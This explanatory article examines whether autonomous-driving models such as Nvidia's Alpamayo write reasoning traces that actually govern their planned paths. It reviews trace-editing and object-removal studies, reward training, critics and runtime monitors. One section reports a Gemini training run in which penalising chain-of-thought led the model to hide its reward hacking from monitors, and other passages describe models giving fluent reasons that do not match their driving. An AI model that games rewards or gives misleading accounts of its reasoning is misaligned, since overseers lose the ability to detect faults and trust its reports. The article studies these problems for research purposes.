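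Alpamayo 1.5 changed its driving in the direction the replacement trace implied. A trace about a pedestrian or a car in the way shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and a trace that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These changes are small, but they add up in closed-loop simulation. After 5.9 seconds of traces about a car that did not exist, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual. When the researchers used the same procedure to reinsert the model's own trace, the planned path did not change, so the procedure itself was not causing the braking.

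On a second road, the model kept getting stuck and finished none of its four trials. Its traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When a constant instruction to accelerate replaced these traces, the model finished every time.

In ORION, one reasoning trace changed the driving, but its meaning had nothing to do with the effect. The model had written the trace while braking, and when the researchers used it elsewhere, it shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres. With its words shuffled into nonsense, the trace shortened the distance by 0.429 metres. A string that just repeated the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original.

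Nguyen and colleagues caution that CARLA's artificial images differ from the real footage Alpamayo was trained on. This difference probably weakens the cameras' influence and makes the text seem more influential than it would be on a real road, so they treat the measured effects as upper limits. They also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo 1 than in version 1.5, which broadly agrees with the KAIST results.

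*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contradicts both, describing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as "functionally decorative". In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, the researchers gave the model five false traces, which described an approaching pedestrian, an emergency stop for a red light, harder acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The planned path stayed the same for all five, even after the researchers hid the camera images and the motion history from the model.

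This result is hard to reconcile with the other two, since text should influence the model most when it has no other information. The same result would appear if the new text had not reached the action expert, though nothing in the paper suggests this happened. The result also comes from a single scene, whereas KAIST tested 349 events and Uber ran repeated simulations. It is good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 can ignore its trace, but not that it always does.

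In a larger part of the same study, Chembu and colleagues changed the question instead of the trace. They described 1,000 altered situations, such as a light that had turned red, and had each model plan a path for them. Alpamayo 1.5 adjusted its path suitably in 16.8% of cases and left it essentially unchanged in 34%. Its written answer was wrong in 57.4% of cases. Sometimes the path changed in the right way even though the answer was wrong, which suggests that the question can influence the planned path without going through the written answer.

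### Removing an object from the images

Editing a trace can't show whether the model names the right cause, because the images stay the same. So Manalu and colleagues also removed the object a trace had named, such as a stopped truck, from the images and let the model write a new trace and plan a new path.

The removal had to be convincing in every camera view, so the researchers marked the object in each frame, corrected the outlines by hand and used an image-editing model that also erases shadows and reflections. Five people rated its results at 4.61 out of 5 on average. The researchers discarded cases in which something still revealed the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

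None of the new traces referred to the removed object as if it were still there. This is the best result for the traces in the study. It shows that Alpamayo's text depends on the object it mentions, and that the model does not write "truck" just because trucks are common in such places.

The paths were less reliable. In one event, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left side of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right. The two planned paths were nearly the same and both went right, so the second trace described the wrong manoeuvre. If the path did not depend on the truck, the first trace probably gave the wrong reason for it.

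But the researchers kept the motion history from the original recording, which may have indicated the truck's presence. If the driver had already begun to move right, the model could continue that movement even with no truck in the images. The DriveMind models similarly followed their motion history when it was false. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they happen.

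Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog, glare or darkness to the images in 1,996 recordings. When Alpamayo 1's trace changed, even by a word, the model's path moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the trace stayed the same. They suggest using changes in the trace as a warning during a drive. The result does not show that the change in the trace caused the change in the path, because bad images can affect both separately. In darkened images, for example, the trace changed in 39% of cases, but the average error grew by only 5 centimetres.

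### Left and right

In the simplest KAIST test, Manalu and colleagues took the events in which a model's own, unedited trace included a move to the left or right, and checked which side of the starting direction the planned path ended on.

| Model | Events | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) | 0.01 m |
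| Alpamayo 1 | 121 | 59 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) | 7.06 m |

For Alpamayo 1.5, a coin toss would give about 78 matches, give or take six, so a reader could learn practically nothing from the word "left" or "right" about where the path would end. AutoVLA also matched in 66 of 74 cases on the Nvidia events, so the choice of dataset doesn't explain its much better result.

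The endpoint is a poor place to look for a nudge, which weakens what would otherwise be the most damaging finding about Alpamayo's traces. A car that moves left to pass a parked van may return to the middle of its lane well before the 6.4 seconds are over. Its endpoint will then be a few centimetres to one side or the other for no particular reason. Alpamayo often writes about nudges, and one would expect a typical gap of 0.01 metres either if most of these movements had ended in time or if the words had no effect on the paths.

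Bends in the road cause a larger error. The test measures left and right from the direction in which the car is pointing at the start. Over the 89 metres that a car covers at 50 kilometres an hour, a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres takes it about 8 metres to the right:

89² / (2 × 500) ≈ 7.9 m

If the car also nudges one metre to the left around some cones, it still ends about 7 metres to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) ran into this problem in *Drive the Thoughts* when they built an automatic check for Alpamayo 1.5, and solved it by measuring the path relative to the lane. When they compared traces and paths by hand, they found a match in 74 of 100 cases. They had first excluded traces that were wrong about the scene or unsafe, and many of the rest were about keeping to the lane, so this figure can't replace the 46%. But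 it suggests that Alpamayo's traces describe its driving better than random guessing would.

AutoVLA may also have had an easier task. A gap of 7 metres suggests that its "left" and "right" mostly referred to turns at junctions, which a bend in the road or a return to the lane can't mask. The model also receives a driving instruction with each scene, which could make the text and the path agree even if neither affects the other.

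A fairer test would have the model plan two paths for the same event, one with "left" in the trace and one with "right", and check which path lies further left. The bend in the road would affect both paths equally. The mistake edit already produces such pairs, but the study reports only how far apart the paths are, not which one lies further left.

Even with these doubts, the KAIST results show that a model's text can agree with its path while having little effect on it. AutoVLA's text agreed with its path about 90% of the time, yet swapping or negating its decision hardly moved the path. Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed with its path far less often, but changing the decision affected the path more. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, where ORION's text matched its driving best but the text's meaning had no influence on the driving. A developer who measured only agreement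 would have picked the models whose text affected driving least. Training to improve either agreement or influence may not improve the other, and Foutter and colleagues found that training for accurate paths improved the paths more than the reasoning.

### When ignoring the text is the safer response

All these edits create a conflict between the text and the scene. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and the edited trace describes a clear path, a model that followed the trace would drive into the pedestrian. A good driving model should ignore that description. Part of what looks like weak coupling in the KAIST figures may therefore be the model correctly relying on camera input instead of a false statement. Manalu and colleagues also note that a larger shift does not mean a better or worse path.

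Nguyen and colleagues tested this conflict by placing obstacles on the simulated road and inserting traces that falsely described it as clear. They conclude that the text's influence depends on how strongly an obstacle stands out in the images. This is more reassuring for a pedestrian in full view than for one half hidden behind a van, where the images are weak and a wrong trace would have the most influence.

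Scenes with two safe options would give a clearer test. For example, at a row of cones, changing the trace from passing them to waiting behind them would not contradict the images, so a model that plans from its reasoning should follow the new trace. If the path stayed the same, safety could not explain why. The KAIST averages do not separate such scenes from the rest.

These experiments also don't test any model later than Alpamayo 1.5. So far, there seems to be no published repeat of them on Alpamayo 2 Super or 2 Edge, and no published reply from Nvidia to the KAIST study. The results may not carry over to 2 Super, because it is more than three times as large and also writes meta-actions. The meta-actions would make the test easier, because a researcher could change "yield" to "change lanes" and know exactly which manoeuvre to look for in the path.

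## Can training make the reasons and the driving agree?

Alpamayo 1 sometimes plans a path that doesn't match the manoeuvre in its reasoning trace. In *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user dedarrow described simulated drives in which the trace was "nudge left to pass parked car" but the path curved right and the car crashed.

This is one user's report, but imitation training gives little reason to expect better, because during training the model always plans after a correct label and never after a trace it generated itself.

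Nvidia's remedy is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own traces and paths. The user asked for a version trained this way. Nvidia has since applied this training to version 1.5 and, according to its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, to 2 Super.

### How the model learns from scores

The method in *Alpamayo-R1* is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used to train its R1 model. For each clip, the model makes several attempts, each consisting of a trace and a path. Reward programs score every attempt, and the training compares each score with the average for the group:

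Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

weightᵢ = exp(βAᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βAⱼ)

rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the group's average score and Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes attempts with a large weight more probable, and β sets how strongly the best ones dominate. Another term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, to keep it from exploiting quirks of the rewards.

The table shows how this might work for the construction cones, using invented attempts and β = 1. It assumes that two of Nvidia's rewards, a grade from 0 to 5 for the trace and a consistency reward of 0 or 1, are added together.

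| Trace | Path | Grade | Consistency | Total | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nudge left for the cones" | Moves left | 5 | 1 | 6 | +2 | 70% |
| "Nudge left for the cones" | Straight on | 5 | 0 | 5 | +1 | 26% |
| "Nudge left for a parked car" | Moves left | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3% |
| "Keep lane, the road is clear" | Straight on | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1% |

After this update, the model is more likely to write about the cones and to move left. But a good reason with the wrong path still gets far more weight than a poor reason with the right path, because the grade has a wider range than the consistency reward. Developers can change this by weighting the rewards differently.

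Producing and scoring so many attempts takes a lot of computation, so Nvidia uses only some of its clips. It favors clips where the model's probabilities disagree most with the rewards, and mixes in a similar number of random clips to keep training stable.

### What each reward measures

A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason, grades each trace. It receives the camera images from the last moment before the decision, the reference trace from the dataset and Alpamayo's trace. A 5 means the behaviour and the causes fully match the reference. A 3 means the behaviour is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 0 means the trace is unrelated or describes the opposite.

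Nvidia's researchers argue that such a model can check driving explanations reliably even if it would be poor at writing them. That may well be true, but the grade still measures how closely an explanation resembles a label, usually one written by GPT-5.

For the consistency reward, a program converts the planned path into simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left". It then extracts the intended manoeuvre from the trace and compares it with the planned motions using fixed rules. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. If the program can't extract a decision from the trace, the reward is also 0, so the model can't earn it by being vague.

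This rule doesn't check the cause given for an action. If the path moves left, "nudge left for the cones" earns the full consistency reward whether or not there are any cones. Only the grade distinguishes the two cases.

The trajectory reward concerns the path alone:

r = λ₁ ‖x − x*‖² + λ₂ C + λ₃ J

Here x is the planned path, x* is the recorded driver's path, C is 1 if the plan leads to a collision and 0 otherwise, and J measures jerk, meaning abrupt changes in acceleration. A larger value is worse for each term in the sum, so the weights λ must be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

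### Results on a small model

Nvidia published results for a model with half a billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers compared the model before reinforcement learning with three versions trained on different combinations of rewards. In a close encounter, the planned path comes too near another road user.

| Training | ADE | Grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
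|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Grade | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Grade and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Grade, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Training that rewarded only the grade made the model's reasons look much better, but its paths matched them less often. In the cone example, this is like deleting the consistency column, so the model earns the same reward for writing about the cones whether it moves left or drives straight on. The researchers call the result "fluent but causally disconnected explanations".

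Adding the consistency reward fixed much of this. Nvidia's often-quoted 37% gain is the rise from 0.62 to 0.85. Adding a safety reward, apparently all or part of the trajectory reward, sharply reduced close encounters but also slightly reduced consistency.

Before this training, the model in one of Nvidia's examples wrote that the car would slow, stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. After the training, the path included all three steps.

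The critic that gave the grades in the table also supplied the reward, so the rise from 3.1 to 4.5 shows that the model learned to satisfy that critic. Another judge might see less improvement. The consistency score has the same weakness if it uses the same rules as the reward, which seems likely. It is also unclear whether the model had trained on any of the test clips. According to the table's caption, the evaluation covered the full Chain of Causation dataset, which also supplied training clips, but the main text refers to held-out test data.

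The fall in ADE is better evidence. By the paper's description, neither the grade nor the consistency reward compares the path with the recorded one, yet training with both brought the path 20 centimetres closer to it on average. So the training changed the driving as well as the wording. The grade probably brings the text closer to the labelled manoeuvre, while the consistency reward brings the path closer to the text. Since the label describes what the driver did, the path ends up closer to the driver's.

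This doesn't show that the trained model uses its text when it plans, because the text and the path could each move towards the labelled manoeuvre separately.

A score of 0.85 still means that in about one attempt in seven, the words and the path disagree or the program can't interpret the words. The released models may also do worse. The KAIST group found a poor left-right match in Alpamayo 1.5 even though that model had been trained with reinforcement learning. One possible reason, besides the flaws in that test, is that GRPO adjusts the language model, while the car follows the action expert's path.

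### Fitting the words to the path

When a trace and a path disagree, training can remove the disagreement by changing either one. Suppose the trace is "keep speed" but the path has the car braking. The consistency reward is the same whether the model learns to keep its speed or to write "slow down". Changing the trace may be easier, since only a phrase has to change. Although the model writes the trace before the path, it can learn to predict the path from the images and describe that.

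Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, show how closely reasoning and action can agree when the action is chosen first. Their planner chooses a manoeuvre from a list and does not plan a path. To make its training examples, they had a large model choose a manoeuvre and then write reasoning to fit it. They then put the reasoning before the manoeuvre in the finished examples. When they checked 195 scenes by hand, 98.5% of the examples were logically consistent.

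They trained the planner on these examples and then used GRPO with a rule-based consistency reward similar to Nvidia's. On 574 test samples, its reasoning was consistent with its manoeuvre in 97.20% of cases, but it chose the right manoeuvre in only 80.14%. If both figures cover the same samples, the planner gave consistent reasoning for a wrong manoeuvre at least this often:

97.20% − 80.14% ≈ 17%

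The examples have a sensible purpose, since a planner that learns from contradictory text will probably produce more of it. But the labelling model wrote every reason to fit a decision already made, so a high consistency score is not evidence that the reasons came before the decisions.

### Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning

Foutter and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves Alpamayo's reasons along with its driving. The researchers work at Stanford, Nvidia Research and three other institutions, and one of the study's supervisors, Marco Pavone, works at both Stanford and Nvidia. Some of the strongest doubts about Alpamayo's traces therefore come partly from Nvidia, the company that developed it.

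The researchers ran two checkpoints (saved versions) of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 samples from Nvidia's public set of unusual scenes. For each sample, an annotator saw the image with both traces and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which checkpoint's path was closer to the human driver's, sideways and along the road.

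The later checkpoint handled sideways movement better most reliably when its reasoning trace was also better. But it often did better even when neither trace fitted the scene, or when the annotator preferred the earlier checkpoint's trace. For movement along the road, when the two traces were of similar quality, the later checkpoint's advantage was about the same whether or not they fitted the scene. The earlier checkpoint did better only where the trace had changed and both versions were wrong about the scene.

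This is a cleaner test of reinforcement learning than comparing Alpamayo 1 with version 1.5, because version 1.5 also had more training data. But it counts how often one path beat the other, not by how much, and dividing 200 samples into six groups leaves some groups small. Reinforcement learning can also improve a path directly through the trajectory reward, so a better path with an unchanged trace does not prove that the trace has no influence. Foutter and colleagues call the link between trace and path "inconclusive", and the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

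### A formal definition and five checks

The same study proposes to reward faithfulness itself, which requires a definition that a computer can check. The researchers divide a trace into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for the manoeuvre (z₂) and a decision about speed and steering (z₃). With o as the model's input and a as the path, a fully faithful planner would work like this:

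π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

This extends the strict standard of mechanistic faithfulness to every part of the trace, so that each step depends only on the step before it.

Like the hypothetical text-only car, a planner built this way would drive badly, and the researchers' own planner has access to the image while it plans. They treat the definition as an ideal. Testing it would require editing traces throughout training, so they replace it with five simpler checks, all of which a trace must pass to count as consistent.

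| Check | Gemini agreed with the human majority | Pinocchio's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits the image | 78 of 90 | 0.81 |
| The justification fits the description | 79 of 91 | 0.78 |
| The decision fits the justification | 90 of 95 | 0.94 |
| The path carries out the decision | 83 of 94 | 0.88 |
| The path fits the justification | 83 of 94 | 0.90 |

Foutter and colleagues argue that a faithful planner would pass every check if the judge made no mistakes, but their proof assumes too much. Suppose a model describes a speed bump that isn't there and slows down because of what it wrote. The trace is faithful, since it gives the real cause of the slowing, but it fails the comparison with the image. Alpamayo 1.5 may have done something like this with the imaginary speed bumps in Uber's simulations.

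The checks therefore measure a mixture of accuracy and coherence rather than faithfulness. This is still useful for driving, because an engineer wants the model to stop reporting speed bumps that aren't there, whether or not it acts on them.

A model can also write a trace that passes every check and still compute its driving path without using the text. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that passing "filters out unfaithful traces but does not certify the underlying computation".

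### The Pinocchio critic

Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, applies these checks during training. The researchers trained it to output "consistent" or "inconsistent" for each check.

They built its training set from 40,000 driving records in four equal parts. One part had explanations written by Google's Gemini, and another had traces from their own planner. In the third, they swapped the description, justification, decision or path with another record's. In the fourth, Gemini introduced a single subtle contradiction, for example by turning a crossing vehicle that the justification depended on into a parked one. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled all the records.

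Four people judged 100 of the traces to test Gemini's labels. The table leaves out traces on which they split two against two. Those were probably the hardest, so Gemini's agreement with people on a typical trace may be lower than the table shows. On whether a description fitted the image, three of the four agreed with each other fairly well, with scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the fourth agreed with them at only 0.26 to 0.27.

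Pinocchio's accuracy is the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases, measured on 250 records against Gemini's labels. The study compares Pinocchio with Gemini and Gemini with people, so it measures Pinocchio's agreement with people only indirectly. The paper introduces the check on the justification as a comparison with the scene description, but Gemini is instructed to compare the justification with the camera image.

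### Trading accuracy for consistency

The researchers used Pinocchio to train a planner of their own, not Alpamayo. The planner writes a description, a justification and a decision, followed by 24 points covering six seconds. They trained it with GRPO on about 100,000 scenes, using the negative ADE, a bonus for correct formatting and a reward from the critic:

r = Σ log P(consistent), summed over the five checks

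If Pinocchio gives every check a probability of 0.9, this reward is −0.53. If one of these probabilities falls to 0.01, the reward drops to −5.03. One clear contradiction therefore lowers the reward as much as 4.5 metres of ADE does.

For comparison, they trained versions of the planner with other rewards. One used Nvidia's 0-to-5 rubric with an untrained Qwen3-VL as the judge. Another rewarded text that made the planner more confident in its own path. A "swap" version rewarded the planner if its path was more probable after its own text than after text implying a different manoeuvre. The training scenes came from the United States, and the results below come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

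| Reward | ADE | Passed all five checks | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| ADE | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Nvidia's rubric | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own path | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Swap | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| ADE and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

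Compared with rewarding ADE alone, adding Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but also increased ADE by 15 centimetres, or about 4%. That looks like a good tradeoff for most purposes. The pattern was the same on American scenes, where consistency was 64.8% with Pinocchio and 47.4% without it.

Nvidia's rubric achieved most of the same gain, though, reaching 57.5%, and kept the description truer to the image than Pinocchio did. The comparison left out the rule-based consistency reward that Nvidia combines with the rubric. That reward is meant to make the path match the text, which is where Pinocchio did better, so the full Nvidia recipe might have closed the gap.

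Gemini wrote the example reasoning for the planner, labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results. A planner that learned Gemini's habits would therefore score well even where people would disagree with Gemini. The planner also drives poorly. Its ADE is about twice that of Nvidia's half-billion-parameter model, although the two used different clips. The trade-off might look different in a better planner.

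The swap reward comes closest to rewarding the planner for text that actually influences its path, but the planner trained with it passed the checks hardly more often than the one trained on ADE alone. The reward may not have created that influence, or the checks may have been unable to detect it. Editing the planner's traces and measuring how its path changed would have settled this, but the researchers report no such test.

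### Hazards painted into the scene

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, where a planner can't rely on familiar patterns. To test this, they used Gemini to add one hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle on the wrong side or a fallen cyclist. They then used Gemini to compare each model's output with and without the hazard, and to grade whether the text identified the hazard and proposed a suitable response, whether the path was a sensible response, and whether the text, path and hazard were consistent. Only the top mark in each category counted as a success.

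| Model | Text responded | Path responded | All fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Planner trained with Nvidia's rubric | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained on ADE | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5's stated action was to yield, but it steered without slowing down. The stated action of the planner trained on ADE was to slow down, but it sped up. The planner trained with Pinocchio described the cyclist and braked.

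The last column is the basis for the abstract's claim that training for faithfulness improved responses to rare scenarios by 1.6 times over a leading model. The percentages fit 5 successes in 66 scenes for the Pinocchio planner and 3 in 65 for Alpamayo 1.5, with one scene apparently left out because the judge could not decide. With two more successes, Alpamayo would have matched Pinocchio. The ratio is no evidence of a real difference, because if both models were equally good, eight successes would still split 5 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 73% of the time.

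The difference in paths is larger, at about 21 successes against 10, but painted hazards may put Alpamayo at a disadvantage. The researchers describe painting the hazard into the forward camera frame. If Alpamayo's other images still showed a clear road, its images contradicted each other. The researchers also caution that none of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and they treat the results as a rough indication.

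All the models did badly. The best one gave both a fitting reason and a fitting response to a fire or a fallen cyclist in about one of every 13 scenes.

### What rewarding the text can hide

In one of its training runs, Google found that scoring a model's written reasoning had a harmful side effect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought.

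The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the chain of thought, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end it was 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

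1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the chain of thought, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. However, the run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

The comparison with driving holds in one important respect, because a reward that depends only on text can change the text while leaving the behaviour the same or making it worse. In a mild case of this, Nvidia's run with the grade as its only reward improved the reasons, but the paths matched them less often.

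The danger is also smaller with Nvidia's rewards than with Google's penalty. Google penalised its model for mentioning something it was doing, whereas Nvidia rewards its model for naming causes. Nvidia's consistency reward also directly discourages a gap between the stated manoeuvre and the path, and Google's run apparently had nothing similar. Alpamayo's short traces also had little room for revealing details to begin with.

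But Nvidia's grade can penalise a true reason if it differs from the label. In the cone example, suppose that a parked car really did cause the model to move left. Writing "parked car" would score 2 and "cones" would score 5, even though the path and the consistency reward would be the same. Training would then make the true reason rarer. Similarly, a model that brakes for the stripes of a crossing would get a higher grade by writing "pedestrian".

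Engineers most need to find such cases, because a strange reason may be the only visible sign that the model is relying on the wrong cue. After training on the grade, the same model could produce the expected reason for the same faulty plan. The consistency reward would not help, because the stated manoeuvre and the path would still agree.

No published experiment shows whether reinforcement learning made Alpamayo's paths depend more on the objects named in its reasons. Researchers could find out by running the KAIST group's object-removal test on checkpoints from before and after that training. If this dependence increased as the grades rose, the reasons would have become better explanations of the driving, but if only the grades rose, training would have improved only how the reasons were written.

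Developers could also avoid the risk by rewarding only the path and keeping the traces as an independent test, much as Google says it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. In Foutter and colleagues' experiment, rewarding ADE alone still raised the share of consistent traces from 27.7% to 43.4%. A developer who chose this route would give up the further rise to 61.4%, but no critic would have taught the model to make its traces convincing.

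## Can engineers use the traces to find faults and catch bad plans?

Engineers could use Alpamayo's traces to search recorded drives for failures, diagnose a particular failure, or raise an alarm while the car is driving. Searching is the least demanding use, because the words only have to appear more often with the right clips than with the wrong ones. For a diagnosis, the trace must name what actually produced the path in that case. An alarm doesn't require the true cause, but it must distinguish the rare bad plan from the sound ones within a fraction of a second.

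### Searching and labelling recorded drives

A team that wants every clip in which the car braked near a pedestrian could search the traces for "pedestrian". The search would find the right clip even if the model braked because of the crossing's white stripes but wrote "pedestrian" in the trace. Its usefulness depends on how many relevant clips it misses and how many irrelevant ones it returns.

Nvidia's meta-actions suit this job because a developer can search for "yield" without guessing how the model phrased it. On 94,000 internal clips, Nvidia scored 2 Super's meta-actions by dividing the number of correct labels by the total of correct, wrongly added and missed ones. The model scored 74.59% for steering and 61.91% for speed. If wrongly added and missed labels are equally common, about a quarter of the clips returned by a search for a speed label would be wrong, and the search would miss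 about a quarter of the right ones. That is good enough for a person who will watch the clips anyway, but less suitable for automatic training labels, which may go into the next model unchecked.

Searching the traces for objects is less consistently reliable. Mayumu and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1's traces with automatic labels of the objects around the car. Mentions of a vehicle ahead were correct 98.1% of the time, and mentions of crossing traffic 75.4%. In 94 of 282 plans, the trace left out a pedestrian, which they call a critical blind spot. However, they counted anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, including many people on the pavement whom a driver would rightly ignore.

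Nguyen and colleagues at Uber built simulated scenes that give a cleaner measure, because each contains only one thing that matters. A car blocking the lane appeared in Alpamayo 1.5's trace every time. A pedestrian in the lane appeared in the trace in 76% of cases when more than 10 metres away and in 86% when closer. A red light appeared in only 24% of cases when more than 20 metres away, but in 88.5% when within 10 metres.

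A clip contains many traces, so a search that accepts any mention should find most of these scenes. It will also return more invented details, which appeared in 17–19% of the traces about a pedestrian in the lane. The results also depend partly on random sampling. When Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1 three times on each of 100 clips, changing only the random seed, the explanation varied in 88 clips.

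### Diagnosing one failure

If the self-driving car passes too close to a stopped car that the trace doesn't mention, this looks like a perception failure under Nvidia's scheme for reading traces alongside trajectories.

But a trace can omit something the model has detected. In Uber's simulations, Alpamayo 1.5's traces mentioned a stopped car in the next lane in 99% of cases when it was far away, but in only 72% when it was 10 to 20 metres away. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the model filtering out a car that no longer mattered. If the model detected the car but wrongly filtered it out, more training on detecting cars would not help.

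An engineer could ask 2 Super whether there is a car on the right and get an answer with a box around the car. That would show that the model can find the car when asked, but not that the car affected the original path.

The trace is more useful as a first guess, which the engineer can test by erasing the named object from the images, as the KAIST group did. If the path stays the same, the next things to check are the motion history and other objects.

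The closest published example of using the traces to find a fault comes from Uber's simulations, where a stuck car started moving again after researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's traces about imaginary speed bumps. This showed that the problem was in the text. The replacement was a workaround by outside researchers and did not repair the model.

Neither Nvidia nor any of its partners seems to have published a case in which an engineer read a trace, found the cause of a failure and fixed it. Nvidia lists debugging among the popular uses of its simulator, and its August blog recommends the traces for diagnosis without reporting a fix. In November, Nvidia reported that 2 Edge's driving in simulation had improved by 48.9%, but credited reinforcement learning. Companies rarely publish their debugging records, so the lack of a published case is only weak evidence that traces don't help, but for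 now the claim that they do rests on its plausibility.

### Is the trace right, and does the path match it?

According to *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 provides no score for ranking its paths, so an alarm during the drive needs some sign of a bad plan other than the model's own confidence. *Drive the Thoughts*, by Yu and colleagues at the University of Virginia, proposes using the trace. A monitor would treat the stated manoeuvre as a specification and check whether the trajectory meets it.

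This makes sense only if the specification is a good one, so the researchers separate two questions. A trace is reliable if it describes something the car should do, and consistent if the trajectory does it. They define reliability as three conditions that must all hold:

Reliable(c, o) = G(c, o) ∧ S(m(c), o) ∧ L(c, o)

Here c is the trace, o is what the model observed and m(c) is the stated manoeuvre. G requires every stated reason to be visible in the scene, S requires the manoeuvre to be safe, and L requires the reasons to justify the manoeuvre. A trace about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead fails G if that vehicle is in the next lane. "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" fails S if a car is coming the other way. A reliable trace may still be unfaithful, since a red light can be a good reason to stop without being what made the model stop.

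The researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, on scenes that Nvidia had reconstructed from real drives, and saved 150 traces with their trajectories. They chose scenes to cover Nvidia's 40 scene labels, then favoured runs with kinds of decision not yet in the sample, and filled the remaining places at random. Two researchers judged reliability from the video and the trace, without using the trajectory, so that a strange path could not influence their judgement of the trace. After they practised together on 20 pairs, one labelled the rest and the other independently labelled 10 of those. They agreed on reliability in 9 of the 10, which is encouraging, but the sample was very small.

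They judged 100 of the 150 traces reliable. Of the other 50 traces, 43 cited something the scene did not support, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent. Some had two of these faults.

| Stated decision | Reliable traces |
|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Look for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
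| Change lanes | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yield | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The traces were therefore least reliable for the manoeuvres where a second check would be most useful. The overall failure rate was one in three on this deliberately varied set. It is probably lower in ordinary driving, much of which is lane keeping.

### Comparing the words with the path

Among the 100 reliable traces, people found 26 whose trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues then tested how well three kinds of automatic monitor could find those 26.

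The simplest monitor is a reconstruction of the rule-based check behind Nvidia's consistency reward. It uses a list of about 200 phrases to extract the manoeuvre from the trace. The other monitors give the trace to an AI judge, which scores the match from 1 to 5, and they raise an alarm at 1 or 2. One gives the judge positions and speeds measured relative to the car's starting direction. The lane-aware monitor also gives it the car's distance from the centre of its lane, taken from a detailed map.

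The researchers tried four judges. Three were language models: the small Qwen3.5-4B, the larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The fourth, Jev 1.14, outputs a probability for each score and writes no text.

| Monitor and judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
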